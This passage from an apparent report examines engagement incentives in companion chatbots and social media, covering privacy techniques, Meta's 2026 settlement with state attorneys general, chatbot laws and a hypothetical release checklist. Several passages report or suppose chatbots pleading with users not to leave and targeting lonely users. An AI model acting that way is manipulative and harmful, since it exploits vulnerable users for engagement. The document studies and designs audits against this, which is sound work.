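A company cannot train on, target adverts with or sell data that it has deleted. Data minimisation therefore survives a bankruptcy or a change of management better than most promises do. Participants in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues sent an average of 11 messages a day. At that rate, a service that deletes messages after 30 days holds about 330 from each user, and one that keeps them for five years holds about 20,000. But deletion also makes the character forget the user, and many users value being remembered.

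A company can enforce purpose limits in code for data it has to keep. Each item gets a label listing its permitted uses, and a system must declare its purpose before it can read the item. If Twitter had labelled phone numbers "account security only", its advertising software could have received an error message instead of a match. However, engineers can lose the labels when they copy data to a new system, and the labels do not carry over into a model trained on the data. A manager can also order engineers to change a label, so the company should log changes where an auditor can see them.

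Processing on the user's own device lets a company learn about its product without collecting chats. Suppose software on each phone checks whether tonight's farewell contained a plea, and then tosses a virtual coin. On heads the phone reports the truth, and on tails it reports yes or no at random. A "yes" from one phone proves nothing about its owner, but across all phones

reported rate = 0.25 + 0.5 × true rate

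If 30% of phones report a plea, the true rate is 10%, and with 100,000 reports the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to measure a common breach but not a rare harm. If 1 user in 10,000 is in danger, the margin of error is about fifty times that rate. To find those users, the company has to examine conversations, so its promises of privacy and user protection can conflict even when it isn't pursuing engagement.

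Private defaults protect people who never open their settings, but a company can later reverse them. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists private Instagram accounts for teenagers among the practices the company will maintain under a court-enforceable settlement.

### In the business model

Advertisers pay for attention, so a company without adverts has less reason to prolong conversations. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertising, arguing that adverts would reward time spent and return visits, whereas the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also said it would explain its reasons if it revisited the decision, so the pledge is not a permanent restriction.

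The main objection to subscriptions is that they reward retention. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400 at $20 a month. Cutting cancellations to 4% raises this to 25 months and $500. Users who feel that a character needs them are less likely to cancel. But each message uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue, so the company gains little from prolonging a conversation. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to lengthen conversations more than the incentive to create attachment. Replika, for example, carried no adverts but still often gave manipulative replies in the farewell audit.

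### Meta's settlement with the states

Courts can impose changes that a company would not make on its own. Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, announced on 26 August 2026, ended the states' case over addictive design in the second week of its trial. NPR reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement hours after the parties filed it. PPC Land (2026), which gives the fullest account of the terms, reports that the judgment took effect the next day.

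The main terms apply by default to users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states. Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026) reports that the first changes began reaching Instagram in December.

| Feature | What Meta must do | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Offer a feed with only followed accounts, newest posts first | Late December 2026 |
| Interruptions | Show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pause the app at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Late December 2026 |
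| Daily limit | Block use after two hours across both apps | About 27 February 2027 |
| Night | Block use from midnight to 6 a.m. | About 27 February 2027 |
| Notifications | Mute them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | About 27 February 2027 |
| Likes | Hide the number of likes and reactions | About 27 February 2027 |

Meta must also block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Only a parent can loosen the time limits, which don't count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes. When a teenager reaches the daily limit, Meta may not suggest that she open her messages, watch a long video or switch to another of its apps. This last restriction comes close to a rule for the goodnight chatbot, because it limits what a product may do to keep someone who is due to leave.

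Other settlement terms would work well as guardrail metrics. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, so a false assurance to parents can now breach a court judgment.

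The feed option is limited because the ranked feed remains the default and teenagers have to choose the unranked one. Meta must offer them the choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off, and it may not preselect an answer. More people will probably choose the unranked feed when asked directly than would find it in a buried setting. Parents who use the supervision tools can make the unranked feed the default, and their child then needs permission to change it back.

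Meta had resisted offering this default to anyone. Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* quotes Mosseri's 2024 claim that people in Meta's tests of such a feed used Instagram less and became less satisfied with it over time. Experiments on chronological feeds also found a fall in use. The claim about satisfaction deserves more caution because Meta has an interest in it, but a child whose parent chooses this feed may not like it better.

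### Age checks, the auditor and what the settlement leaves out

The protections for teenagers depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Within a year, Meta must assess the age of every user in the participating states. If it uses a commercial method, it can mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Teenagers mistaken for adults could miss the protections. The digital rights group EFF (2026) points out that the settlement doesn't limit how often Meta can mistake adults for teenagers, though it does require an appeals process.

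EFF also objects to the effect on privacy. Meta must watch for behaviour that suggests someone has evaded an age check, and parents who supervise an account can see the usernames of everyone who exchanges messages with their child. Meta must delete the data it collects solely for age checks, but only within "a reasonable period of time". The settlement therefore strengthens Meta's protection promises partly by having it learn more about its users.

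An independent auditor will monitor Meta's compliance with the settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the auditor. The auditor can question staff, inspect systems, obtain raw data and internal documents, and take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

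This is far more access than outside researchers have, but accounts differ on how much the public will learn. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. *Beyond Meta* (2026), a report by the consultancy Protiviti, describes public reporting of audit findings. Both could be right if the auditor's conclusions become public but the data behind them does not. Parents would then be unable to check the details themselves.

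The settlement lets Meta keep infinite scroll, a feed that never ends. EPIC's larger complaint is that Meta can also keep using behavioural data to work out how to hold people's attention. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He compared the daily limit to rationing a teenager to two hours of cigarettes. He is right that a time limit doesn't change what teenagers see in those two hours, but the comparison is too harsh on a product they also use to talk to friends.

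### Limits that depend on competitors

If one company limits teenagers' use, they may open another app. A research letter in *JAMA*, described in naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną*, used phone records from 1,803 young Android users to estimate how many the settlement would affect. Facebook and Instagram accounted for about a fifth of their time on five large platforms. The two-hour limit would have affected 7.7% of the young people, compared with 63.1% if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had applied it too. The overnight block would have affected 77.8% of those who used Meta's apps, so it may matter more than the more publicized two-hour limit. The researchers did not estimate whether the restrictions would benefit teenagers, and two of them have been expert witnesses in lawsuits over social media.

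Meta and its rivals may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. The invented figures below show each company's profit from teenagers after legal costs, with Meta's first.

| | Rival has no limits | Rival has limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta has no limits | 70, 70 | 100, 50 |
| Meta has limits | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |

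Both companies would earn more if both had limits than if neither did. But each company earns more without limits, whatever the other does. If new lawsuits cost any company without limits a further 40, limits would become the better choice in either case. Meta would earn 50 with limits and 30 without them if its rival had none, and 75 with limits and 60 without them if its rival had them.

The settlement gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's competitors. By PPC Land's count, Meta owes about $12.2 billion whatever happens, and about $5 billion more only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. All three must accept equivalent time limits and age checks, and any with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe comparable payments. Meta's summary mentions only YouTube and TikTok. If the rivals adopt the limits, Meta's daily cap falls to 60 minutes per app, and the overnight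 block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If a state does not meet the payment condition within ten years, Meta keeps that state's share of the $5 billion.

Meta is therefore committed to the strictest limits only when its competitors cannot profit from them. The extra payment of about $500 million a year is also small for what it might achieve. It equals roughly 0.2% of Meta's advertising revenue, annualized from the second quarter of 2026. Meta could gain overall if equal rules prevented even a small loss of users, although the tighter limits would also cost it something.

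Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals. She also objects that private settlements can impose rules that the First Amendment would stop a legislature from passing, without giving users, including children, a chance to challenge them. TikTok has since copied the idea in a settlement with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Keller finds TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's, so states that join may get money without the equal rules that Meta's framework needs.

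As of December 2026, none of the three competitors had agreed to Meta's terms. Connecticut's attorney general told Schatz, in *Connecticut AG*, that TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube are among the next targets. Even if all three joined, teenagers could still move to companion chatbots. The settlement's condition can be extended to new social media platforms that become large enough, but not to products whose main function is AI chat.

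### Laws on companion chatbots and addictive design

Legislators can set one rule for all competitors at once, though they have often avoided regulating engagement directly.

| Measure | Main requirement | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Disclosures and suicide protocols for companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
| California's AB 1709 | No personalised feeds or autoplay for users under 16 | Due on 1 January 2027, with court challenges filed in November |
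| China's rules on human-like services | Controls on chatbots that simulate human company | In force since July 2026 |
| EU proceedings under the Digital Services Act | Large platforms must assess and reduce risks from their design | Preliminary findings in July 2026 |

SB 243 requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suidical thoughts and, every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An injured user can sue. Earlier drafts would also have made operators prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators dropped that provision. The law therefore does little to stop a chatbot from pleading with an adult who tries to end a conversation.

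China's regulator more directly addressed chatbots that try to keep users from leaving. Its December 2025 draft would require services offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way out and not obstruct users who want to leave. It also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. An auditor could test the exit requirement with the same scripted farewells that De Freitas and colleagues used.

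AB 1709 goes further than Meta's settlement because it would remove personalised feeds for under-16s instead of offering an alternative. Meta has accepted a feed without recommendations as an option, but it is suing to stop California from making it compulsory. Silberling, in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*, reports fines of up to $50,000 per affected user. The companies argue that the law violates their freedom of speech, as Meta (2025) had already argued against an earlier Californian law, SB 976. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that no court had ruled by 6 November.

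The European Commission's preliminary findings on addictive design cover infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, according to PPC Land. These include a feature that the American settlement does not cover. The findings are accusations, which the company can answer before the Commission decides. The fine for breaching the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act relies partly on the platforms' own risk assessments. Knight-Georgetown Institute contrasts these assessments with internal figures cited by plaintiffs in the United States, which suggest that in three months of 2023 an Instagram feature recommended adults suspected of inappropriate behaviour with children to nearly 2 million minors.

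JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 US states that passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. It advises legislators to target design features instead of content, and lists prolonging conversations and giving users weak ways to disengage as risky features. It found little evidence yet of a general causal link between such features and emotional harm. Laws that make companies report results would help researchers learn which restrictions work.

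### A release checklist for the goodnight chatbot

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 earlier remedies, covers product design, transparency, accountability and continuing oversight. A company can apply the same ideas before a court orders it to. The hypothetical checklist below is for the maker of the companion chatbot. Each item has an owner who can stop a release and has no message or revenue targets.

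| Promise | Measure | Limit | Owner | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters never discourage anyone from leaving | Replies that trained readers mark as discouraging, in 3,000 test farewells | 8 | Head of user protection | An auditor sends its own farewells from ordinary accounts |
| Characters tell the truth about who can read a chat | Wrong answers to 500 questions about confidentiality | 0 | Privacy officer | A consumer group repeats the questions |
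| The company trains only on chats from users who agreed | Unique phrases from 100 accounts that refused, found in the training data | 0 | Privacy officer | The auditor plants the phrases and searches for them |
| The company deletes chats within 30 days of a request | Test chats still in storage on day 31, out of 100 | 0 | Head of security | The auditor inspects storage and backups |
| The product does not draw people away from their friends | Contact with friends after six months, compared with users of the old version | Rule out a fall of more than 0.05 SD | Head of research | A university team analyses the answers |

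If the test required a perfect score to match the word "never", a version that pleaded in only 0.1% of farewells would fail 95% of the time. With a limit of eight pleas, that version almost always passes, while one that pleads in 0.5% of farewells passes less than 4% of the time. On a service with a million farewells a night, even 0.1% means 1,000 pleas a night, so an honest company would publish the rate it tests for and reword the promise to match.

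The test farewells should vary in wording and length, and some should come from users who seem lonely or easily led, since a model can learn to treat them differently. People reviewing the replies should count mild disappointment, such as "oh, already?", as well as open pleading. The company also needs to test the instructions and characters it ships, because the underlying model may behave well by default but not when told to play a possessive boyfriend.

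Checking the promise about friends takes six months and needs about 6,300 survey respondents in each group. The company can launch the new version to some of its users while it waits, but the head of research must be able to withdraw it afterwards. A survey of that size would still miss severe harm to a very small number of users, so the company also needs a separate system of reports and clinical review.

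Suppose a new version draws 3% more messages, but its readers find 14 cases where it discourages users from saying goodbye. The version fails, and the extra messages can't offset that because the table has no row for engagement. The growth team can look for a version that gets the 3% increase another way. The chief executive can still overrule the head of user protection, but only by sending the auditor a signed explanation before the launch. If that explanation cites the 3% increase, the company will have provided written evidence for the fourth part of the test.
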